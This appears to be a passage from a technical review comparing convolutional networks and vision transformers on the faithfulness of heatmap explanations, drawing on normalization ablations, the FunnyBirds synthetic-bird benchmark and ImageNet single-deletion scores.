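Batch normalization, common in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel (one feature map) separately. Layer normalization, common in transformers and used in ConvNeXt, rescales all channels together. Group normalization rescales the channels within each group together. The table shows the number of subsets that keep half the probability.

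| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalization | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller filters or windows, layer normalization | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller filters or windows, group normalization | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller filters or windows, batch normalization | 673 | 943 |

Switching from layer to batch normalization removed 78% of the subsets in both networks and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. The Swin with batch normalization still uses attention, but its subset count is much closer to a ResNet's than to the original Swin's. This is the study's best evidence that whether a network uses convolution or attention doesn't determine the behaviour.

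Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few channels can dominate the prediction under batch normalization because it never rescales channels relative to each other. The strongest channels did stand out more in the versions with batch normalization, but nobody tested whether they cause the behaviour. Layer normalization isn't sufficient for compositional behaviour, since the distilled DeiT-S uses it but doesn't behave compositionally. Testing a ResNet-50 with layer normalization would help, but the researchers did not try this.

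The results for each of these versions come from only one trained network. In a separate check with three random starts, Swin-T averaged 6,349 subsets with a standard deviation of 488, and a ResNet-50 with a newer recipe averaged 214 with a standard deviation of 68. Drops as large as those in the table are therefore unlikely to result from random variation in training.

### How the fill value changes the counts

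The blurred fill is a larger worry, because it still shows coarse shapes and colours. When Jiang and colleagues set the hidden patches to zero, which makes them grey, Swin-T's count of subsets fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769. ResNet-50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T still has about six times as many subsets as ResNet-50, down from about 24 times with the blurred fill.

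The grey fill also changed the minimal sets. Swin-T had 10.0 sets of 7.0 patches, and ResNet-50 had 6.6 sets of 7.7 patches. Swin-T now had more and smaller sets, which is supposed to indicate a disjunctive network. Jiang and colleagues suggest that grey patches also weaken the evidence for rival classes, so Swin-T needs fewer patches to be confident. Swin-T and ConvNeXt may also draw more evidence from the blurred background than ResNet-50 does. The normalization experiment used only the blurred fill, so its effect may be smaller with another fill.

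### Testing one network with another's heatmap

Networks may also differ in which parts of the picture they use. In Jiang and colleagues' cross-testing, one network's heatmap determines the order in which pixels appear, and a second network classifies the partly blurred pictures. The heatmaps came from iGOS++, which searches for a small region that preserves the prediction when shown and destroys it when removed.

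The researchers rescaled each insertion score $s$ to $(s-b)/(t-b)$, where $b$ is the tested network's average confidence on fully blurred pictures and $t$ is its average confidence on intact ones. A rescaled score can exceed 1 if the network is more confident about partial pictures than about whole ones.

| Tested network | Heatmap from VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
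| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

VGG19's heatmaps work fairly well on every network, but ConvNeXt's heatmaps work poorly on VGG19. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer networks use. But VGG19 may also do badly with other networks' heatmaps because it performs poorly on partly blurred pictures. The rescaling wouldn't correct for this, because it fixes only the two ends of the curve and doesn't change its shape.

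Comparing scores within a row avoids this problem and makes the families look less distinct. Swin-T does slightly better with heatmaps from VGG19 than with those from DeiT-S, another transformer. Networks of the same design also disagree somewhat. When the researchers cross-tested Swin-T networks that differed only in their random initialization, the average score was 0.87. A two-dimensional plot of all the similarities does group the networks by family, so the families probably differ modestly in the features they use.

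### A stricter count of alternatives

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) criticizes the beam search for accepting a set based only on the probability of the original top class, even if another class gets a higher one. This matters little at the 90% threshold, since 94% of the sets the search found on ResNet-50 preserved the top class. It could matter more for the subsets that keep only half the probability.

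Their own search, MultEX, isn't tied to a grid and requires the original class to remain the top prediction. They used it to look for sufficient sets with no pixels in common in about 3,900 ImageNet pictures. These are the shares of pictures with at least two such sets, calculated from their counts.

| Network | Original class on top | Also keeping 90% of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 48% |
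| ViT-B/32 | 31% | 5% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 98% | 13% |

ResNet-50 has real alternatives much more often than the transformer, which supports part of what Jiang and colleagues found. ConvNeXt again falls between the two families. It needs only a few pixels to predict the right class, but many more to reach high confidence. However, ViT-B/32 uses unusually large 32-pixel patches, and MultEX can hide part of a patch, so damaged tokens may explain some of the transformer's low count.

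The size of the smallest sufficient set doesn't separate the two families. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured it on 15 networks, filling the removed pixels with zero. The set took up 5 to 8% of the picture for ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, and 5 to 7% for EVA, a very large vision transformer. It took up 10 to 16% for ordinary ViTs, 13 to 14% for ResNet-152, and 23 to 25% for Inception, an older convolutional design.

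### Causal overdetermination in ViT-CX

In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) seem to say the opposite of Jiang and colleagues. They write that vision transformers often show causal overdetermination, which sounds disjunctive because it means that any of various small parts of the picture would be enough for the correct prediction.

Their evidence comes from building an explanation method, ViT-CX, which turns the patch tokens of a late layer into 768 soft masks and merges similar ones to leave about 63. It applies each mask to the picture, adds noise so that the model can't recognize a hidden object by its outline, and records the class probability. As in RISE, it then averages the masks, weighted by these probabilities. On ViT-B/16, the class probability averaged over the masks was above 0.9 for 21% of ImageNet's validation pictures.

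If nearly every mask gets a weight close to 1, a pixel's weighted sum depends mainly on how many masks leave it visible, so the heatmap shows mask coverage instead of importance. Dividing each pixel's sum by its coverage corrects this. On a DeiT-B, the correction improved the deletion score from 0.303 to 0.211 and the insertion score from 0.727 to 0.802.

The correction is useful whether or not the claim about transformers holds, and the evidence for that claim is weak. Soft masks dim much of the picture without hiding it. Before merging, the masks had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same pattern, so several may leave mostly the same region visible. High probabilities under these masks therefore don't show that separate small parts are each enough. Xie and colleagues also didn't run this test on a convolutional network, and instead cite Naseer and colleagues' finding that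 transformers tolerate missing patches better.

The two findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Xie and colleagues measured whether a prediction survives masking, while Jiang and colleagues measured how it weakens once the evidence is barely sufficient. The first invented network, which needs any six of ten patches, is both compositional and overdetermined. It has 210 sufficient sets, but any two of them overlap. If overdetermination requires sufficient sets that don't overlap, though, the MultEX counts suggest that it is more typical of ResNet-50 than of a ViT.

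### The limit of one score per region

None of these studies tested whether such differences change faithfulness scores, so any effect on heatmaps is inferred. In the first invented network, all ten patches matter equally, and a correct heatmap gives them equal scores. The deletion score is 0.63 whatever order the patches are deleted in, so even a correct heatmap does no better than the random-heatmap control.

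In the second network, removing one patch from each of the three pairs destroys the prediction fastest, while adding both patches of one pair restores it fastest. A heatmap ranks the patches in a single order, which can't begin with one patch from each pair and also with both patches of one pair, so no heatmap can get the best possible score on both deletion and insertion.

Real networks show similar effects. Chockler and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognised a tennis racket from either of two parts of the racket, or from part of the player's shorts. A heatmap could mark all three places without showing that each was enough by itself.

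The same region can even help or hurt a prediction depending on what else is visible, and a single number per region can't express that. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, for example, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 classified as a ladybug, as it did the whole picture. With a few more pixels from the same picture, the prediction changed to a young newt.

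It is hard to predict which kind of network this favours. Jiang and colleagues compare compositional behaviour to a sum, and a heatmap can describe a sum exactly with one score per region. This may be why heatmaps are so faithful for BagNet, the convolutional network that averages scores from small pieces of the picture. By that reasoning, ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt should be easier to explain than ResNets, unless they have so much spare evidence that removing a region doesn't change their output.

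A bad score can still come from the heatmap method rather than the network. When Kelly and Chockler added pixels in the order ranked by Grad-CAM, it took about 2,600 pixels on average to recover ResNet-50's prediction and about 30,500, or 61% of the picture, to recover Swin-T's. A search based on masking found much smaller sets of pixels that were enough for the same Swin-T, so the model did not need most of the picture and Grad-CAM had ranked the pixels poorly.

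## A test on synthetic birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests several explanation methods on each network and removes parts of an image without producing an unfamiliar picture. Both choices make it easier to tell whether a low score comes from the network or from the explanation method. The birds are computer-generated, so the researchers can take off a beak and render the scene again with whatever was behind it. They don't have to choose a value to fill the gap.

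### How the birds are made

Every bird has the same plain body, with attached parts chosen from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 6 kinds of wings and 9 tails. The researchers picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species. They rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, varying the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

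In half of the training set, the researchers removed a random number of each bird's five parts, from none to all, so the networks were already trained on birds with missing parts before the test. A bird without its tail may fit several species, so they counted every species with all the remaining parts as equally correct. The test also doesn't require retraining a second network, so the heatmaps explain the same network that the test measures.

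The main comparison is between two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and one transformer, ViT-B/16. All three started from ImageNet weights and were trained on the birds with the same procedure, apart from the learning rate. Their training data is therefore similar, as is their accuracy. VGG16 classifies 99% of the test birds correctly, ResNet-50 100% and ViT-B/16 98%.

### The correctness score

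For each test picture, the researchers remove one part at a time and record how far the network's score for the right species falls. They also add up the heatmap's values inside each part's outline. The correctness score measures how well the two rankings of the five parts agree:

$$\text{Correctness}=\frac12+\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n ,$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for picture $n$. A perfect ranking gets 1, a reversed one gets 0, and 0.5 means no correlation.

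Suppose removing the wings lowers the score most, followed by the tail, beak, feet and eyes. If a heatmap swaps the wings and the tail but gets the rest right, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the picture contributes 0.95 to the average. The highest average in the study, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58, so even the best heatmaps often put parts in the wrong order.

The score is the rank correlation with single deletions discussed earlier, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Hesse and colleagues later adapted it to ImageNet photographs. Its weakness here is that four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. Even without the tail, which comes in the most versions, there is only about a one in seven chance that another of the 50 species has the same remaining parts. A good network can therefore do without any single part, and the order of the drops from deleting each of the five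 parts may depend on small differences.

Adding up heatmap values also favours large parts. A heatmap with the same positive value everywhere would rank the wings above the eyes just because the wings cover more pixels. On a network that relies mostly on large parts, this useless heatmap would score above 0.5. The published results don't include a uniform or random heatmap, so we don't know how much part size contributes to the scores, or whether it helps all three networks equally.

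### Completeness, contrastivity and the mean score

The other two scores test different properties. Completeness first requires a list of important parts, which are those that hold more than a certain share of the heatmap's total. Four checks then use this list:

- whether it covers a set of parts that is enough to identify the species
- whether the network keeps its prediction when only the listed parts remain
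- whether the prediction changes when the listed parts are removed
- whether the list leaves out parts and background objects that barely affect the network's score

The last check counts for half of the completeness score, because a heatmap that marked everything would otherwise do well.

Contrastivity measures whether heatmaps for different species differ in the right way. For each bird, the researchers choose two other species that each share two of its parts, for example one with the same beak and tail and another with the same wings and feet. The heatmap for the first species should give more weight to the beak and tail, and less to the wings and feet, than the heatmap for the second. Guessing would get about half of these comparisons right.

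The mean score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single number is enough to compare methods, and some of the results below differ depending on whether correctness or the mean score is used.

### Five methods on three networks

Five explanation methods have every score defined on all three networks. Input times gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and the absolute version of integrated gradients ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the species.

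| Method | Correctness: VGG16 | Correctness: ResNet-50 | Correctness: ViT-B/16 | Mean: VGG16 | Mean: ResNet-50 | Mean: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input times gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
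| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The table leaves out LIME because the researchers used a version that only marks pixels as important or unimportant. Such a map can't rank the parts, so they entered zero for correctness and contrastivity. LIME's completeness was high, at 0.86 to 0.91, but averaging it with the two zeros gives a mean of about 0.3 on each network.

ViT-B/16 has higher correctness than ResNet-50 with four of the five methods, but lower correctness than VGG16 with four of the five. Averaged over the methods, correctness is 0.68 for VGG16, 0.66 for ViT-B/16 and 0.55 for ResNet-50. The two convolutional networks differ more from each other than either differs from the transformer. Someone who compared ViT-B/16 only with ResNet-50 would probably have concluded that transformers have more faithful heatmaps, but might have concluded the opposite after comparing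 it only with VGG16.

The gap between VGG16 and ResNet-50 probably doesn't come from how they combine evidence, since Jiang and colleagues found similar counts for the closely related VGG19 and the original ResNet-50. However, they used photographs rather than synthetic birds.

Input times gradient is the only method with higher correctness on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16, and this exception means little because its scores are close to 0.5 on every network. RISE has the largest difference between the two networks, scoring 0.79 on ViT-B/16 and 0.56 on ResNet-50. It darkens random regions of the picture, but the networks learned to handle missing bird parts, not dark blotches. ResNet-50's poor RISE heatmaps may therefore have the same cause as its poor LIME heatmaps in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. That can't be the full explanation, because VGG also performed badly with black patches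 in those experiments, yet RISE does well on VGG16 here.

Grad-CAM's correctness is much higher on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, but its mean score is slightly lower. Contrastivity lowers the mean, because the adapted Grad-CAM scores 0.48 on ViT-B/16, no better than guessing, against 0.78 on ResNet-50 and 0.93 on VGG16. Resolution may also affect the correctness scores. Grad-CAM usually works on a 7 by 7 grid in ResNet-50 and a 14 by 14 grid in VGG16, and a beak can easily disappear in the coarser one. But the absolute version of integrated gradients works on single pixels and shows a similar gap between the two networks.

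### Differences between training runs

The researchers trained each network twice and kept the more accurate version. They also compared the two versions' scores, using integrated gradients and input times gradient, to see how much the scores depend on the training run. These figures are the larger of the two score differences for each network.

| Network | Difference in correctness | Difference in mean score |
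|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.031 | 0.039 |

With integrated gradients, ViT-B/16 leads ResNet-50 by 0.01 in the mean score, and VGG16 leads ViT-B/16 by 0.02 in correctness. Both gaps are well within this variation. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 differ by 0.15 with Grad-CAM and by 0.23 with RISE. These gaps look too large to come from chance, although nobody repeated those two methods on the second training run.

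A bigger limitation is that each design has only one representative. Retraining ViT-B/16 shows how much that network varies, but not how Swin or DeiT would behave, or ConvNeXt, which behaved more like a transformer than like ResNet-50 in several earlier experiments. Testing two convolutional networks was enough to show that the family isn't uniform, and testing a second transformer might have shown the same about transformers.

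### Methods made for transformers

Hesse and colleagues also ran two methods on ViT-B/16 that don't work on the convolutional networks. One of them, the relevance propagation of Chefer and colleagues, reached a correctness of 0.74 and a mean of 0.86, the best mean of any method on ViT-B/16. The best mean on VGG16 is also 0.86, from Grad-CAM, which has a correctness of 0.75. The best mean on ResNet-50 is 0.81, from integrated gradients. On correctness alone, RISE on ViT-B/16 scores 0.04 higher than the best method on VGG16.

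Attention rollout scored a surprisingly high 0.76 on correctness and 0.81 on completeness. Its map is the same for every species, so the researchers entered zero for contrastivity, which lowers its mean to 0.52. A map that doesn't depend on the species can still rank the parts well if the network attends most to the parts that matter for the right answer. Part size may also help, since rollout's values are never negative.

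BagNet, the convolutional network that averages scores from small pieces of the picture, has the highest mean in the study (0.90) and a correctness of 0.76.

### Later studies with the same birds

*OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) added a sixth method on all three networks. For each picture, the method treats every layer as a linear step, holding attention weights and similar quantities fixed, and multiplies the steps together. The resulting pixel contributions add up exactly to the class score, but the final heatmap is less exact because the method then discards negative contributions, removes outliers and smooths the result.

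Correctness was 0.74 for ViT-B/16, 0.71 for VGG16 and 0.53 for ResNet-50. Wróbel and colleagues list a mean of 0.89 for VGG16 and 0.87 for ViT-B/16, but the three scores they give for VGG16 also average 0.87. With this sixth method, ResNet-50 still ranks last and the other two models score about the same.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) repeated the RISE test with the original trained networks. The correctness scores were 0.558 for ResNet-50, 0.726 for VGG16 and 0.788 for ViT-B/16, all within 0.005 of the published ones. The calculation is therefore reproducible, but the repeat can't show whether other trained networks of the same design would score similarly.

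Besides removing parts properly, the test also used pictures in which they were painted over with either colours from their surroundings or a background texture. DECAF, the explanation method under test, compares the full picture with a version lacking one part as both are gradually revealed, and credits the part with differences in the same direction as the final one. The second method measures how much the network's score changes when one part is removed. The table gives plain rank correlations, so zero means no agreement.

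| Method and test | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, parts removed | 0.901 | 0.616 | 0.850 |
| DECAF, parts painted over | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Size of change, parts removed | 1.000 | 0.757 | 0.983 |
| Size of change, parts painted over | 0.306 | 0.388 | 0.277 |

With proper removal, DECAF ranks the networks in the same order as the average over the five original methods. Painting over the parts instead moves VGG16 from first place to last. The scores for proper removal are high partly because both methods measure the same change that the test uses. Proper removal is still the better test, because the networks never trained on painted-over birds. But the true order of the parts, which the heatmaps are supposed to match, evidently depends a good deal on the removal method.

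The third row of the table may also help explain ResNet-50's low scores. If removing a part always lowered the score for the right species, the size of the change would rank the parts perfectly. It does for VGG16 and nearly does for ViT-B/16, but not for ResNet-50. Removing a part probably often raises ResNet-50's score, and a heatmap that ignores signs would rank such a part too high. This fits the first table, where ignoring the signs of integrated gradients lowers correctness by 0.06 for ResNet-50 and only 0.02 for ViT-B/16, and raises it by 0.02 for VGG16.

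Other recent work has raised the scores on ResNet-50 without comparing it to a transformer. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines heatmaps for named concepts, here the five bird parts, and reaches a correctness of 0.64. The method has an advantage in this test because it is given the parts and weights each by how far the class probability falls when its region is blacked out. It doesn't yet work for transformers. *SIC* (2025) reports 0.72 for a network designed to be interpretable and built on ResNet-50, and Hesse and colleagues had already measured 0.69 for B-cos, a modified ResNet-50 whose training pushes its weights to align with the input. So a convolutional network, even one based on ResNet-50, doesn't have to score low on correctness.

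### From cartoon birds to photographs

The birds are cartoons whose species differ only in five separate parts. In a photograph, evidence may also come from texture, background or the arrangement of objects, and removing it usually leaves a less natural picture than removing a cartoon bird's beak. Hesse and colleagues tried real background images and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these distractions and the results hardly changed. This makes the scores more robust for these birds, but it doesn't tell us much about networks that rely on such cues.

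Wróbel and colleagues also tested VGG16 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and again neither network scored consistently higher. They set random groups of pixels to zero and correlated the network's output with the heatmap values. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients scored higher on VGG16, while plain gradients and OMENN scored higher on ViT-B/16. All the correlations were below 0.07, and setting pixels to zero creates images unlike those the networks were trained on, a problem the synthetic birds were designed to avoid.

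## A test on ImageNet with networks retrained for missing patches

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), Hesse and colleagues again removed one region at a time and compared the effects with the heatmap, this time using ImageNet photographs. Photographs don't have removable parts such as beaks, so they deleted square patches instead. Before testing each network, they trained it on pictures with a missing patch so that it would be familiar with such gaps.

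### The in-domain single-deletion score

The study's measure is the in-domain single-deletion score, where "in-domain" means that the test pictures resemble the training pictures. For one network and one explanation method, it works like this:

1. The researchers fine-tune a trained network, which means training it a little further, here for 30 passes through ImageNet. Half of the pictures lack one of their 16 patches, chosen at random.
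2. They divide each test picture into a 4 by 4 grid. In a 224-pixel picture, each patch measures 56 by 56 pixels.
3. They fill one patch with the dataset's average colour and record how far the score for the correct class falls. They use the logit, which is the class score before softmax. Then they restore the patch and do the same with the other 15.
4. They add up the heatmap's values inside each patch.
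5. They compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all test pictures.

In symbols,

$$\text{Score}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle H_{n,m}\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16},\ \big\langle f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16}\Big),$$

where $H_{n,m}$ is the heatmap's sum in patch $m$ of picture $n$, $f$ is the logit, $x_n^{(m)}$ is the picture without patch $m$, and $r$ is the rank correlation. Each drop compares an intact picture with a damaged one, which is why the fine-tuning uses equal numbers of both.

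Suppose a picture had only four patches, and deleting each one lowered the logit by 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2 respectively (the negative number means the logit rose). A heatmap with sums of 50, 15, 25 and 10 ranks the middle two in the wrong order, so its rank correlation is 0.8. If another network were less sensitive to missing patches and its logit dropped by half as much (1.5, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1), the same heatmap would still get 0.8, whereas a deletion score would differ between the two networks.

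For every network, a random heatmap scores zero on average, and a heatmap that listed the measured drops would score exactly 1. All patches are the same size, so a uniform heatmap gains nothing here, unlike in the bird test. A heatmap that always marked the centre would probably score above zero, because photographers tend to put the object there, but the study doesn't include this control.

Removal tolerance can still matter indirectly, because the order of the drops can be accidental when a network barely reacts to any single deletion.

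### What the fine-tuning changes

Hesse and colleagues also measured accuracy with the worst patch missing. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly whichever one of the 16 patches is missing. The table gives percentages.

| Network | Before: intact | Before: worst patch missing | After: intact | After: worst patch missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 36.4 | 72.1 | 46.3 |
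| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.9 | 76.9 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 46.9 | 78.8 | 57.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4 | 57.9 | 82.7 | 64.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 55.2 |

With one patch missing, ResNet-50 loses 34 percentage points before fine-tuning and ViT-B/16 loses 24. Fine-tuning reduces these losses to 23 and 18 points, which halves the gap between the two networks.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. Across the inputs of three removal tests, a ResNet's accuracy ranged from 42% to 73%, and a ViT's from 40% to 50%. After fine-tuning, each network's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, although the ViT's best accuracy was about three points lower than before.

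As with other retraining, the new heatmaps may not explain the original network, but fine-tuning changed the predictions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 only slightly. The probability of the correct class changed by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the two original networks. Hesse and colleagues give no such comparison for ViT-B/16.

The ranking of explanation methods hardly depended on the fill value. The rankings with random noise and with a blurred picture had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for the average colour. These rankings were much more stable than the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues, probably because the network was fine-tuned separately for each fill. Five ResNet-50s fine-tuned with different random seeds also gave nearly identical rankings. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored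 between 0 and 0.06, but their ranking stayed similar. However, these checks only cover the ranking of methods, and comparing architectures also requires a stable ranking of networks.

Fine-tuning did change the ResNet-50 scores. The uniform version of integrated gradients in the table below starts from an image of random pixel values.

| Explanation method | Original ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 |
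|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, uniform | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient, absolute | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients, uniform and absolute | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Input times gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Of the 19 methods that Hesse and colleagues ran on both versions, 17 scored lower after fine-tuning. Greater tolerance of missing patches doesn't seem to lower scores by much on its own, at least on this network. If it did so by making the network's drops come in a more random order, all methods should lose a similar share of their score, however good their heatmaps. Grad-CAM lost almost a third, while uniform integrated gradients lost only 2%.

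The best score on the fine-tuned ResNet-50, 0.255, is still low. Even the best of these methods gives only a rough idea of which patches matter more than others.

### VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16

For most methods, heatmaps are most correct on VGG-16, less so on ResNet-50 and least on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues published this comparison as a plot without numbers. On ViT-B/16, relevance propagation and uniform integrated gradients tie for first place, and attention rollout ranks in the middle.

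You later recomputed the score for some methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using only those that each network classified correctly. The ResNet-50 results for the two versions of integrated gradients are within 0.003 of the original ones.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, uniform | 0.494 | 0.252 | 0.137 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.400 | 0.194 | 0.125 |
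| DECAF, five steps | 0.640 | 0.361 | 0.089 |
| Size of change, sign ignored | 0.673 | 0.378 | 0.062 |

All four methods rank the networks in the same order, and the gaps are large. With uniform integrated gradients, VGG-16 scores almost four times as high as ViT-B/16. Since no method in the original study did clearly better than this one on ViT-B/16, the transformer also comes last if each network is scored with its best method, and even relevance propagation doesn't close the gap.

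The last row helps to explain ViT-B/16's low scores. As in the bird test, ranking regions by the size of their effect would work perfectly if every deletion lowered the logit. On ViT-B/16 this ranking does barely better than chance, which suggests that deleting a patch raises the logit about as often as it lowers it. A good heatmap for this network would have to separate patches that help the class from patches that hurt it, because the size of a patch's effect is almost no use by itself.

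Signs also matter on ResNet-50, where ignoring them halves the score of uniform integrated gradients. Earlier tests that removed many pixels in sequence had favoured absolute values. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a contribution's size matters more when much of the picture is gone, and its sign when the picture is nearly intact.

The logit for a class can rise without the network becoming more confident in that class. Adding the same amount to all 1,000 logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the probability of "sailboat" can even fall while its logit rises if other logits rise more. Some of the disorder in ViT-B/16's drops may come from shifts common to all the logits. Repeating the test with the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit would show how much, but neither study did this.

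### Whether architecture explains the order

Taken at face value, these results suggest that transformers produce less faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks, and the score used here is better suited to comparing networks than deletion or insertion is. But the three networks differ in much more than whether they use attention, and several other design choices also changed the score.

Among ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, heatmaps became less correct as the networks got deeper. VGGs showed the same trend. Making ResNet-50 wider lowered the score for almost every method. Removing batch normalization raised the score for every method. Also removing the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, raised it further for almost every method.

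Jiang and colleagues found that networks with batch normalization behave less like a sum, which fits the effect of batch normalization in this test. But it can't be the main reason for the order of the scores, because ViT-B/16 has no batch normalization and still scores lowest. The number of parameters can't be the main reason either, because VGG-16 has about 138 million, ViT-B/16 about 86 million and ResNet-50 about 26 million.

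Accuracy is a more serious alternative explanation. Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and found that more accurate networks tended to have less correct heatmaps. ViT-B/16 is the most accurate network in the study, so by this trend it would score low whatever its architecture. The most accurate convolutional network, ResNet-152, is about four points less accurate. ConvNeXt would be a fairer comparison because it can match the accuracy of transformers of similar size, but neither Hesse and colleagues nor You used it for this score.

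It is also unclear whether higher accuracy itself makes heatmaps less faithful. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on groups of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, and tested 90 saved networks. For Grad-CAM, the correlation between heatmap values and the effects of removing pixels did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy for any of the three designs.

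They also tested CRAFT, which explains a prediction through visual concepts extracted from inside the network. Its faithfulness rose with accuracy on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not on VGG16. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures that rose depend on how far the network's predictions or accuracy fall when concepts are removed. In a barely trained network, neither can fall far, so the score may be low even if the explanation is good.

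The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Hesse and colleagues compared fully trained networks of different designs, while Göller and colleagues followed the same designs through training. Perhaps the design changes that make networks more accurate, such as added depth, also make heatmaps worse, while accuracy itself does not. The Grad-CAM result would be more convincing if Göller and colleagues had first trained their networks on pictures with missing regions.

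### BagNet and the value of locality

BagNet-33, which averages scores from small squares of the picture, gets 0.797, more than three times the best result on the standard ResNet-50. Each cell of its last feature map depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. The heatmap shows each square's score, so it breaks the output down exactly, as a class activation map does.

ResNet-50 also ends with an average over positions, but each of its last cells depends on a much larger part of the picture. Deleting a 56-pixel patch can therefore change cells far from it, whereas in BagNet-33 it can change only the cells whose squares overlap the patch. BagNet-33's score is still below 1, probably because some squares straddle the edge of the patch and the filled patch still provides some evidence.

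BagNet-33 also shows that a network can tolerate missing patches and still get a high score. After fine-tuning, it loses only 13 percentage points of accuracy when the most damaging patch is removed, less than ViT-B/16 loses. Deleting patches has small effects, but the heatmap predicts the order of their sizes well.

If BagNet's heatmaps are so good because of locality, global attention should make heatmaps worse, which is a plausible reason why ViT-B/16 comes last. Testing this would require a transformer with similarly narrow attention throughout, and Hesse and colleagues included none. Locality can't be the only factor, since removing batch normalization helped without changing the size of the receptive fields.

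BagNet's locality lowers its accuracy. After fine-tuning, it classifies 68% of intact pictures correctly, against 77% for ResNet-50. The B-cos version of ResNet-50 scores 0.314 and loses less accuracy, only about one point compared with the standard version.

### Why ViT-B/16 does better on birds

In Hesse and colleagues' bird test, ViT-B/16's heatmaps were more correct than ResNet-50's with four of five methods. The table shows the bird scores, converted back to plain rank correlations, beside You's ImageNet results.

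| Network | Integrated gradients: birds | Integrated gradients: ImageNet | Size of change: birds | Size of change: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

With integrated gradients, the two convolutional networks score about the same in both tests, but ViT-B/16 falls from 0.30 on the birds to 0.12 on photographs, which moves it from above ResNet-50 to below it. Removing a bird part almost always lowers ViT-B/16's logit for the right species, but removing a patch of a photograph seems about as likely to raise the logit as to lower it.

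Accuracy could explain part of the contrast, since all three networks classified the birds almost perfectly and ViT-B/16 lost its advantage there. But VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were also far more accurate on the birds than on ImageNet, and their scores with integrated gradients barely differed between the two datasets.

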